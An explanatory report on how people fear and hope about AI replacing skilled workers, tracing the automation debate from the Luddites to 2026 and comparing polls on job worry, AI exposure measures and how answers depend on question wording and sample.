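# Public Fears and Hopes about AI Replacing Skilled Workers, and How They Shape Arguments about Automation

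## What do people fear, and hope for, when AI can do skilled work?

Skilled work, such as law, medicine, programming, translation or illustration, needs long training or a professional qualification. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing part of it. Some people fear losing their income, or the part of the job they trained for. Others hope to hand over tedious tasks, or to see legal and medical advice become cheap enough for people who now go without. One person can feel both. People have argued about machines replacing skilled workers for at least two centuries, and they often misunderstand one another because they use the same words in different senses.

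By late 2026 the strongest AI systems can finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and they have proved new results in research mathematics. Elsewhere, people use AI much less evenly. *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models, estimates that language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. People were using Claude for 33 per cent of those occupations' tasks. Both numbers are rough, because the first relies on ratings from 2023, when the systems were far weaker, and the second leaves out what people do with other companies' products.

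### Terms

Replacement means AI doing a job, or enough of its tasks that employers need fewer people. Augmentation means AI doing some of the tasks while the worker stays and produces more or better work. The same software can lead to either. If a drafting tool lets one solicitor do the work of two, the firm may take on more clients or dismiss a solicitor. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a proposal for updating what students learn, therefore distinguishes substitution, where AI takes over particular tasks, from displacement, the net fall in demand for labour after accounting for productivity gains.

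Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do, or that researchers observe it doing. Most studies start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of about 900 occupations. On a 2023 scale by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes at the same quality, ½ if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Researchers then average the scores, usually giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working week. Suppose a translator spends half her time drafting (score 1), a fifth matching terms inside a client's own systems (½), and the rest meeting clients and taking responsibility for the final text (0). Her exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6.

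That 0.6 measures exposure, not a 60 per cent chance that she will lose her job. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate 18,796 tasks, and they insist that exposure is neither adoption nor displacement. They also found that the ½ matters a great deal. With the ½, their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark does, but it counts more if only tasks scoring 1 are included. No data can settle the right value, because the question is how much credit to give to software that nobody has built yet.

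Workers can also mean different things by "losing my job to AI". An agency may stop employing translators altogether. A translator may keep her job but spend the day correcting machine drafts, perhaps at a lower rate, and lose the part of the work she enjoyed. Or employers may keep their current staff but stop hiring beginners. In that case nobody is dismissed, and the unemployment rate may not change, since young people who never find a first job may return to study or leave the labour force. Anthropic reports tentative signs of such a slowdown in hiring among Americans aged 22 to 25. A slowdown would also affect older workers' professions, which draw their senior people from former juniors.

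Workers replaced by AI could lose more than pay. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory where Jacobs works. About a quarter valued their job mainly for the money, a third mainly for purpose, learning or a sense of contributing, and the rest mainly for company or status. Most said they would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120 per cent of it. Answers to a hypothetical offer are weak evidence of what people would do, but they help explain why promises of compensation reassure some workers and not others.

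### Four separate statements

"Will AI take translators' jobs?" sounds like one question. People who answer it tend to run four statements together:

- AI will be able to do this work.
- Employers will use it in place of people.
- That would be bad (or good).
- I am worried (or hopeful).

Claims about what AI will be able to do and what employers will do are forecasts, which can be checked against events once they have a date. Saying that the outcome would be bad is a value judgement, and expressions of worry or hope describe how the speaker feels.

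Marta, a hypothetical translator, is 54 and puts Polish contracts and court papers into English. She thinks AI will very probably translate a contract as well as she does within three years. She doubts that employers will then drop translators like her, because clients want a named person to answer for mistakes. If employers did drop them, she thinks the result would be good on balance, because tenants who cannot afford a translator could read their leases. These views are consistent with each other and with her worry, which comes from having a mortgage and no other trade.

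A colleague could share Marta's view of what AI will be able to do and still expect agencies to shed most of their staff. AI may be able to do a task but go unused because of legal constraints, missing software, the need for human checking, or cost. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which was rated fully feasible for a language model in the 2023 ratings, though the company had not seen anyone use Claude to do it. Jobs also depend on demand. If translators become four times as productive and customers want only twice as much translation, agencies will need half as many translators, but if customers want five times as much, agencies will need to hire.

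People who agree about what employers will do may still disagree about whether the change is good. Two people may both expect half of all translators to lose their jobs, but judge this differently because one is thinking of the tenants and the other of the translators, or because one believes that people should do this work for its own sake. People's feelings don't always match their judgements either. Marta approves of an outcome that frightens her, while a colleague who retires next spring may think it a disaster for the profession without worrying about it.

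Reasoning in the other direction also fails, because neither Marta's worry nor a software seller's enthusiasm is evidence that AI can translate a contract. People may still let their answer to one question influence their answer to another, but a survey question such as "Are you worried that AI will replace you?" makes this hard to detect. Someone might answer "no" because she thinks the software is poor, trusts her employer, or would be glad to leave.

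### Two centuries of worry about machines

The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1817, objected more to how employers used the machines than to what the machines could do, though their name now refers to anyone who dislikes technology. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes them as skilled artisans with specific grievances. Nottinghamshire stocking knitters objected to wide frames that made cheap, shoddy stockings, and to employers who hired "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, faced a shearing frame that needed less skill and gave a worse finish. War had also closed export markets, and food was expensive. In a letter of February 1812, included in The National Archives' *Why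 did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate named resentment of employers who undercut the going rate as the leading motive.

The hopeful case was in print at the same time. In a Manchester handbill of March 1812, "An Old Weaver" told spinners and weavers that machinery had quadrupled employment in their trades and that cheap cloth benefited nearly everyone, so "what right have those few to complain?" The handbill has held up on total employment. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) finds no sign of large-scale technological unemployment in the Industrial Revolution. But some workers did have reason to complain. Factories quite rapidly wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity.

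The economist David Ricardo came to agree with the Luddites that machinery could harm workers, at least in the short run. In 1821, in a new chapter for the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he withdrew his earlier opinion that labour-saving machinery benefits every class. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and one year sets half his men to building a machine. The capitalist's profit stays at £2,000, but the following year he has only £5,500 left for wages, so the workers he used to employ with the other £7,500 lose their jobs. Ricardo concluded that the labourers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging machines, because capital would then move abroad and take all the employment with it, and he expected new savings to restore the demand for labour in time.

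John Maynard Keynes expressed both the fear and the hope in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a century living standards in the advancing countries would be four to eight times as high, and a fifteen-hour week might be enough. Yet he thought no country could look forward to that age of leisure "without a dread", because people had learned to strive and not to enjoy. Working hours did fall, from roughly 2,950 a year per worker in the rich economies in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, according to Mokyr and colleagues. Skilled workers have had little of the recent gain in leisure. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure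 a week, and college graduates less than one.

Computers revived the argument in the 1960s, when American unemployment was stuck above 5 per cent. In March 1964 President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in his *Letter to the President of the Senate*, asked for a national commission on automation, citing lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty". Thirteen days later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics and activists, sent him a memorandum that expressed far more fear and far more hope than his letter. The committee wrote that computers joined to automatic machines were creating a permanent jobless class. It also argued that the same machines could keep everyone in comfort if the government gave each family an income as a right, whether or not anyone in it had a job.

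Two years later, Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress (1966) published *Technology and the American Economy*, which rejected both complacency and the idea that paid work was becoming obsolete. It argued that technology helped to determine which workers lost their jobs, while weak demand determined how many did: "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment had by then fallen from 5.4 to about 4 per cent after tax cuts, which supported the diagnosis. The members agreed on the analysis, but three union leaders complained that the report lacked urgency, and two industrialists that it gave technology too little credit. Thomas Watson of IBM dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers, because his company made them. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) observes that the commission's phrase proved true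 for the 1960s. Economists dispute whether it will stay true.

Mokyr and colleagues identify three recurring anxieties about technology. The first is that machines will replace labour and widen inequality, at least for a time. The second is moral. Critics of the early factories thought monotonous work degraded people, while modern critics worry about the effects of having no work. The third is that technical progress is nearly over and growth will be too slow. Some of the present hope about AI comes from this third anxiety, because people who mainly worry about stagnation have good reason to welcome the technology.

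### From manual work to the professions

Mokyr and colleagues argue that the old forecasts of mass unemployment failed because early machines could take over only a limited range of human activities and raised demand for others, from mechanics and supervisors to accountants. New products then created whole new industries. The machines of that era could not reason, compute or read. By 2015 the three historians found it "frighteningly plausible" that later ones would, and that large parts of the labour market would suffer, though they noted that people had often said so before. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a prediction that within thirty years 2 per cent of the world's labour force might be enough to produce everything people needed. Thirty years later, that prediction has proved badly wrong. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a response to the historians'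 article, gives the case for still taking the fear seriously, which is that the new machines substitute for brains, while earlier ones substituted for backs, eyes and hands.

Skilled people, such as the croppers, have lost out to machines before. Korn Ferry's *The Original Luddites* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who finds the croppers "remarkably similar" to the artists and translators whom AI now affects. But for most of the computer age, routine jobs looked most at risk, and the usual advice was to get more schooling. The 1964 committee quoted the US labour secretary's remark that the new machines had, on average, skills equal to a high school diploma, and inferred that workers needed at least a diploma to compete with them.

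Measures of exposure to AI now point the other way, towards better-educated and better-paid workers. In Anthropic's comparison, people with graduate degrees make up 17.4 per cent of the most exposed group of American workers and 4.5 per cent of the group with no exposure, and the most exposed earn 47 per cent more on average. Mouchel and colleagues find that giving the rating models current evidence about AI shifts exposure further towards legal, financial and analytical work, and that calibrating the ratings against real use shifts it further still. The calibration has the larger effect but probably overstates the shift, because it relies on what Claude's own users do, though the direction is the same without it. The children of displaced handloom weavers could train as engineers or telegraph operators, but a lawyer or programmer who fears AI has already trained for skilled work and cannot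 be sure that more training would help.

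## How many workers are worried about AI, and how many are hopeful?

In reputable polls, the share of Americans who give a pessimistic answer about AI and jobs ranges from 18 to 71 per cent. Far fewer pollsters ask what people hope for. The polls are more consistent on how opinion has changed. Worry has risen since 2021, most of all among graduates, who used to feel safer than other workers.

### Worry in the United States

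Since 2021 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of the 3,488 people surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Over the same period, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 per cent. In 2026, 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

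Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was introducing many people to AI. Overall concern has hardly changed since, partly because it has risen among younger people and fallen among older people. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, the first time it reached a majority. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent.

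People can be concerned about AI in daily life for reasons unrelated to work, such as fake videos, but Pew has also asked about jobs directly. In the same June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Another 5 per cent expected more jobs, 10 per cent thought AI would make little difference, and 14 per cent were unsure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent.

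Gallup, another American polling company, has included a question in a yearly poll since 2017 about whether workers worry that technology will make their own job obsolete in the near future. The share who worried was 13 per cent in 2017, 15 per cent in 2021 and 22 per cent in 2023. It fell to 20 per cent in 2025 and then rose to 27 per cent in August 2026, as Saad reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). Because the question mentions technology and not AI, these figures also include people such as warehouse workers who are worried about robots.

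Gallup's breakdown by education matters most for skilled work. Between 2021 and 2026, worry among college graduates more than tripled, while worry among other workers barely changed. In 2021, 8 per cent of workers with a college degree were worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, against about 24 per cent of those without one. By 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, the share had risen to 20 per cent among graduates and had not changed among other workers. In 2026 the figures were 29 per cent for graduates and 25 per cent for everyone else, as the Malaysian broadcaster Awani reported in *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026).

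The graduates' current four-point lead means little, because the 2026 poll covered only about 1,200 adults, not all of whom had jobs. *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives that sample size. It also shows that workers now differ more by age than by education, with 34 per cent of those aged 18 to 44 worried, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 45 or over. More people worried about losing benefits (33 per cent) than about technology, and slightly fewer worried about being laid off (24 per cent).

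In February 2026 Gallup asked 23,717 employed adults how likely new technology, automation, robots or AI was to eliminate their current job within five years. Eighteen per cent answered "very" or "somewhat" likely, up from 15 per cent in 2025, according to *‘I don’t need help’*, an Associated Press report by O'Brien and Sanders (2026). Among workers whose employer had adopted AI, the share was 23 per cent. These answers measure perceived job threat, a worker's own estimate that AI will replace or shrink their job.

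### How 18, 27 and 71 per cent can all be right

The table sets these results beside one more, from a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026).

| Source | Who answered | Whose jobs | Period | Kind of answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Sanders, on Gallup's February 2026 survey | 23,717 US workers | Their own | Five years | Expectation: "very" or "somewhat" likely to go | 18% |
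| Saad, on Gallup's August 2026 poll | The workers among about 1,200 US adults | Their own | "Near future" | Worry | 27% |
| McClain and Park, on Pew's June 2026 survey | 3,488 US adults | All jobs in the country | Twenty years | Expectation: fewer jobs | 71% |
| McClain and Park, same survey | The same adults | None (AI in daily life) | None | Feeling: more concerned than excited | 52% |
| Anthropic, November to December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Not specified | None | Worry: "somewhat" or more | 64% |

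One person can answer some of these questions gloomily and others cheerfully without contradicting herself. Marta, the hypothetical translator, is worried but doubts that employers will drop translators like her. In August she would tell Gallup that she was worried, and be counted in the 27 per cent. In February she would have said that her job was unlikely to go within five years, so she would not have been among the 18 per cent. If Pew asked her about jobs across the whole country over the next twenty years, by which time she will be 74, she might well expect fewer.

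Answers seem to depend more on whose job the question is about than on the period it covers. In a Fox News poll of March 2026, also in O'Brien and Sanders, about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years, not far below Pew's 71 per cent for a twenty-year period. Yet about seven in ten employed voters were "not very" or "not at all" concerned that AI could eliminate their own jobs.

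Workers can also worry about losing their jobs without expecting to lose them. Someone who sees a one in ten chance of it may reasonably worry. This probably explains part of the gap between 18 and 27 per cent, although the two Gallup surveys were six months apart and "near future" is vaguer than "five years".

Pew's sample includes retired people, while Gallup's two figures cover only workers. Including retired people slightly lowers the share of Pew's respondents who expect fewer jobs, since 63 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over expect this, compared with 72 to 74 per cent of younger adults.

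A pollster also has to decide how strong an answer must be to count. Gallup adds "very likely" to "somewhat likely" to reach 18 per cent. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, a Gallup analysis, that only 3 or 4 per cent have said "very likely" in most rounds of the survey since 2023. Anthropic showed people a list of 20 possible harms, had them rate each one that concerned them on a five-point scale, and counted everyone who chose the second-lowest point or higher. A stricter threshold would have lowered the 64 per cent figure, perhaps by a lot.

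Some differences between polls remain hard to explain. In June 2026 a poll of about 2,200 registered voters for the news service The Center Square found only about a quarter unconcerned about AI replacing their jobs (17 per cent "not too concerned" and 9 per cent "not at all concerned"), as Columbia Gorge News reported. Three months earlier, Fox News had found about seven in ten unconcerned. Fox News polled only voters with jobs on this question, and asked about their current job, but this probably does not explain so large a gap. A single headline percentage is therefore weak evidence of how many people are worried. When a pollster repeats one question for years, as Gallup has, the changes in the answers are better evidence.

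### What people hope for

Gallup's yearly poll tracks six worries about work but no hopes, so it cannot show whether hope has risen as well. Pew asked American workers about both in a survey published in February 2025. About how employers may use AI in future, 52 per cent said they felt worried, 36 per cent hopeful and 33 per cent overwhelmed. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some workers chose more than one feeling.

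The largest source on hopes is the Anthropic Public Record, a survey that the polling company YouGov ran online for Anthropic in November and December 2025 and weighted to match the US population. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common was curing diseases such as cancer (48 per cent), followed by helping people with disabilities (36 per cent). Technological progress and making life easier tied at 23 per cent. None of these four hopes concerns the respondent's own job. Many people seem to fear AI's effect on their work but hope to benefit from it as patients or relatives.

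Job loss was the top fear in every state. The next most common fears were cognitive dependency, meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves (56 per cent), and misinformation (52 per cent). Job loss was also among the top fears of the 81,000 Claude users the company interviewed separately.

Anthropic warns that the figures for fears and hopes are not comparable, so the 64 per cent for job loss and 48 per cent for curing disease do not show that fear is stronger than hope. People could name as many fears as they liked, and mild worry counted, but they could name only three hopes from a list of 17. The average hope could therefore be chosen by at most 18 per cent of people, and nearly three times that share chose curing disease.

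Anthropic sells AI and chose the lists of hopes and fears. Still, the results are unflattering to the industry, since only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI. The survey also supports Gallup's finding about graduates. Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than those with at most a high school education. Party made little difference, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans worried.

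In the Center Square poll, by contrast, roughly 40 per cent of voters with a high school education or less were "very concerned" about AI replacing their jobs, a higher share than among better-educated voters. Both results could be true if mild worry is now common among professionals while strong worry remains more common among people with fewer savings and alternatives, but neither survey tested this explanation.

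Workers are more enthusiastic when asked about particular tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford University study, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own line of work, drawn from O\*NET, the US government's occupational database. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks.

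The 46.1 per cent figure is a share of tasks, about 390 of them, not the share of workers who want AI to automate their jobs. Tasks that scored exactly 3 were counted as ones workers did not favour automating, even though that score meant they were "moderately" willing to hand the task over. Only 6 per cent of tasks averaged 2 or less and only 7 per cent averaged 4 or more, so workers had a moderate interest in automating most tasks.

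Workers who gave a rating of 3 or more could choose their reasons from a list. They chose freeing time for more valuable work in 69 per cent of cases, repetitive work and better quality in just under half of cases each, and stress in a quarter. People were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks if they enjoyed them or feared for their jobs, though both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

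Asked how much human involvement each task would need, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose an equal partnership between person and AI, which reflects a hope that AI will augment their work. Workers in arts, design and media, however, favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of the tasks. One participant there wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

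The study also shows how much the share of workers who report a fear depends on whether the pollster mentions it. In a recorded interview at the start, the researchers asked people how they envisioned using AI in their daily work. Twenty-eight per cent expressed some fear or negative feeling, most often a lack of trust in the software's accuracy. Only 23 per cent of that group, or about 6 per cent of all participants, brought up being replaced. Workers who fear being replaced may not mention it when asked how they would use AI, whereas the 64 per cent in Anthropic's survey were shown a list of harms.

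Shao and colleagues recruited workers through LinkedIn and through Prolific and Upwork, websites where people find paid surveys and freelance work, so their participants were used to working online. The study covered only tasks done on a computer and averaged no more than about eight ratings per task. The workers answered between January and May 2025. Software can now do many of these tasks far better, so the hypothetical system they were asked about now exists for some of the tasks.

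Anthropic's respondents were less enthusiastic. For most of the 14 kinds of work listed, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs. Even for research, where 75 per cent thought AI at least as good as people, nearly half wanted none. Part of the difference must come from the question. A worker may welcome software that completes one familiar, tiresome task but say no to AI in "research" or "data analysis", which could be the best part of the job.

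### Other countries

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality, but a mix of concern and excitement about AI generally. The United States ranked third for pessimism about jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

Europeans divide almost evenly between fear and hope when a poll offers both as answers. In spring 2025 YouGov asked more than 11,000 adults in Britain, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria and Spain whether generative AI, such as ChatGPT, was a threat to their job security, an opportunity, or both. On average a third chose each answer, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, so two thirds saw at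 least some threat and two thirds saw at least some opportunity. In Germany, 26 per cent saw only a threat and 37 per cent saw both, according to the University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*.

Other European surveys, which word their questions differently, give figures between one third and two thirds. CESSDA, a consortium of social science data archives, describes a survey in which roughly 40 per cent of respondents believed that AI put their jobs at risk. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), almost half of Europeans feared that AI could threaten their employment or income, which may include people who do not expect to lose their jobs.

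The Exeter team was struck by how similarly opinion divided in different countries. Women were more likely than men to see a threat in most of the countries, and people over 30 were more likely than younger people to see one in all of them. Class made a larger difference. In Britain, 58 per cent of people who called themselves working class saw a threat to their job security, compared with 32 per cent of those who called themselves middle or upper class.

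The age finding seems to contradict Gallup, which finds more worry among younger Americans. But both can be right if people between 30 and 44 worry most, because the European study counts them as "older" and the American one counts them as "younger". The class gap is harder to reconcile with the growing worry of American graduates, though class and education are not the same, and British professionals may feel safer than American graduates do.

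Countries with similar dividing lines can still have different levels of worry. In another survey, YouGov asked people in several Western countries about AI's effect on 17 areas of life, and subtracted the negative answers from the positive ones. Job security had the worst average score and varied most between countries. Britain scored −56, Italy +6 and Spain +10.

Workers in Asia differ as much in their views. *Vietnam workers keenest on AI in South-east Asia* (See, 2026) reports a survey in which Vietnamese workers were the most enthusiastic about AI in the region, and 36 per cent of them used generative AI nearly every day. Workers in Singapore doubted that AI would make them more productive and were wary about their job security. Four months later, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA published *Over half of workers see AI as top threat to job security* (Wong, 2026), which reports a survey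 by the consulting firm PwC in which 53 per cent of workers saw AI taking over more tasks as a top threat to their jobs.

### People who use AI

Vietnam's workers were the keenest on AI and also used it the most. Within countries, too, people who use AI are less worried about their jobs. In the Exeter study, 48 per cent of British non-users saw AI as a threat to their job security, against 21 per cent of users. In Hungary the figures were 29 and 16 per cent. In Anthropic's survey, 70 per cent of Americans who never use AI were worried about job loss, against 54 per cent of those who use it every day at work.

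Any survey that reaches mostly AI users will therefore tend to look hopeful. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public-sector workers in several countries, more than 70 per cent of whom used AI. It found that 75 per cent of AI users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of non-users. If 70 per cent of respondents are users and 40 per cent of non-users are optimistic, overall optimism is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 40, or 64.5 per cent. If only 30 per cent are users, roughly the share of American employees who use AI at least a few times a week, overall optimism falls by 14 points to 50.5 per cent, even though the rates within each group are the same.

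Some samples consist entirely of AI users. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website in April and May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data, but the Stanford researchers drew their own conclusions. In 17,004 of the conversations, users touched on what AI or other technology would do to jobs or careers, and an AI model rated how optimistic they sounded. It rated 63 per cent as moderately or highly optimistic, 35 per cent as neutral or mixed, and 2 per cent as pessimistic. Optimists therefore outnumbered pessimists by nearly thirty to one, while Pew found in the same period that Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by almost six to one.

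This is largely a selection effect. People who avoid AI because they dislike it don't use Claude's website, so they are missing from the sample. There are many of them. In Gallup's February survey, about four in ten workers who had AI tools available but did not use them gave reasons such as ethical opposition, worries about privacy or doubt that the tools would help. The ratings are also a rough measure of feeling. Nobody asked these users whether they were hopeful, and a person who asks Claude how to stay employable may sound positive but feel frightened. The researchers tested their rating instructions by hand on small samples of other conversations, but could not check the ratings against the Claude conversations.

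Users may be more hopeful because experience reassures them, either by showing what the software gets wrong or by making them better at their work. Anthropic mentions both possibilities, and both would suit a company that wants more users. But hopeful people may also be more likely to take up AI in the first place. Anthropic accepts that explanation for its heaviest users, who are less worried than the public about every harm on the list, saying the difference "probably reflects differences in the outlook of early adopters". A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

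In four rounds of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, Makridis found that workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or a year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. These results suggest that using AI does not reliably ease workers' fears about their own jobs.

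The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Makridis compared frequent users with occasional users, while the Exeter and Anthropic figures compare users with people who don't use AI, some of whom have no job to lose. Gallup asked about the respondent's own job within five years, and Anthropic asked about job loss in general. A programmer who uses AI all day could be less alarmed than her neighbours about the economy but more alarmed about her own job. Frequent users also see which parts of their work the software can already do.

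## How well do workers judge the risk to their own jobs?

It is too early to check most of these judgements. If an American told Gallup in February 2026 that her job was unlikely to disappear within five years, her answer cannot be confirmed until 2031. In the meantime, researchers compare workers' worries with their occupations' exposure to AI. This can show whether workers are paying attention to the technology, but not whether they are right about their jobs, because a worker may know things about her employer and clients that exposure scores leave out.

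### Does worry follow exposure?

Workers in occupations more exposed to AI worry more, though the link is loose. The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which draws on the company's interviews with 80,508 Claude users. The interviews asked open questions about people's hopes and fears for AI but mostly did not ask about occupation, career stage or job risk, so Anthropic had Claude infer these from the answers. Claude inferred occupation from passing remarks and from answers to the opening question, which asked what the person had last used a chatbot for. It counted people as seeing a threat if they wrote that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or would probably do so soon.

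Anthropic then compared the answers with its own measure of exposure, the percentage of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. The share of people who saw a threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. That implies a difference of only 6.5 points between an occupation where people use Claude for half the tasks and one where they use it for none. People in the most exposed quarter raised the worry three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter. Such a small rise could produce that ratio only if very few people in the least exposed jobs raised the worry.

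Early-career workers were much more likely than senior ones to see a threat to their jobs. Claude could infer career stage for about half the respondents, for example by treating someone who mentioned homework as early-career and someone who hired staff as senior. The finding fits tentative signs that American employers have slowed hiring of young workers. Early-career workers also seemed to gain less from AI. Among respondents who mentioned who benefited from their use of it, 60 per cent of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80 per cent of senior ones.

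This evidence depends on Claude at every step. Claude conducted the interviews and classified the answers, and the exposure measure counts what people do with it. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since a match between exposure and worry makes its exposure measure look more valid. The respondents had personal accounts and chose to take part, so the sample leaves out people who use Claude only through an employer and people who avoid AI. Anyone who did not mention a risk to their job was counted as not seeing one. If Claude sometimes assigned people to the wrong occupation at random, the true slope is probably steeper than 1.3. If programmers wrote more about AI, and so had more chances to mention a fear, the true slope is shallower.

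Surveys without these weaknesses have similar results. Makridis matched workers in Gallup's nationally representative surveys to the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and found that those in more exposed jobs were more likely to fear losing them within five years. The difference began to widen in early 2026. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a representative British sample, 24 per cent of workers expected to lose from AI's effects on their own work and 10 per cent expected to gain. Their answers correlated with experts' exposure scores, but also with education, gender, age and sector. In Jacobs's survey, 40 per cent of white-collar workers felt threatened, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers, which is the order one would expect from the exposure scores.

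Exposure can also make people hopeful. According to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, highly exposed workers tend to expect better earnings and job prospects because they think AI will make them more productive. Workers in exposed jobs who aren't worried may therefore be aware of the technology and expect to benefit from it.

Americans' hopes about AI matched employers' plans better than their fears did, at least at the end of 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked about 1,300 household heads about AI in a monthly survey in December 2024 and again a year later. Its paper *Shaping the Future of Work* (2025) compares the first round of answers with a government survey of businesses. In industries where more firms planned to increase their use of AI, somewhat more workers feared losing their jobs. The correlation was 0.37, where 1 is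 a perfect match, and one that strong would appear by chance 18 per cent of the time if there were no real link. The correlation between firms' plans and workers' expectations of higher productivity was 0.77, which would almost never appear by chance.

Fear then spread to workers whom exposure scores had already identified as exposed to AI. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5 per cent to just over 10 per cent within the year. In 2024 no respondent with a doctorate or a professional degree was worried. A year later, 14 per cent of those with doctorates and 11 per cent of those with professional degrees were. A survey of this size includes few people with doctorates, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

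Much of the variation in worry has nothing to do with exposure. Makridis found that employees who strongly agreed that they felt respected at work, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven points less likely to fear losing their jobs to AI. Anthropic's slope implies a difference of about that size for fifty points of exposure, although the two surveys measured fear differently. Gallup sells advice on managing staff, so it has an interest in finding that managers matter. It is also unclear whether good managers reassure their staff or inform them accurately about their risk, since employees whose organisations value them may well be safer.

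General pessimism also goes with worry about AI. For *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy research organisation, surveyed more than 1,500 workers. Workers were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to call AI a threat to their own career if they were dissatisfied with that career, thought good jobs were hard to find, or thought America no longer valued hard work. Education and age made no statistically significant difference. The group's statistical model explains only some of the variation in workers' worry about their own careers, and the group attributes about 45 per cent of that explained part to such beliefs. The model's only measure of exposure to AI was whether people did office, manual or service work. People who are dissatisfied with their careers may also have worse jobs, and so more reason to fear for them.

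### Do faster workers feel safer?

People who use AI at work have evidence about their own tasks that exposure scores don't capture, but they draw different conclusions from it. Anthropic had Claude rate how far AI had changed the speed of each respondent's work, from 1 (much slower) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much faster). Perceived job threat was U-shaped across this scale. People whom AI had slowed down often felt threatened, and among everyone else, perceived threat rose steadily with the speed-up. The slowed-down group included artists and writers who found the tools too rigid to help them, yet feared that AI would spread through their field and leave them less work.

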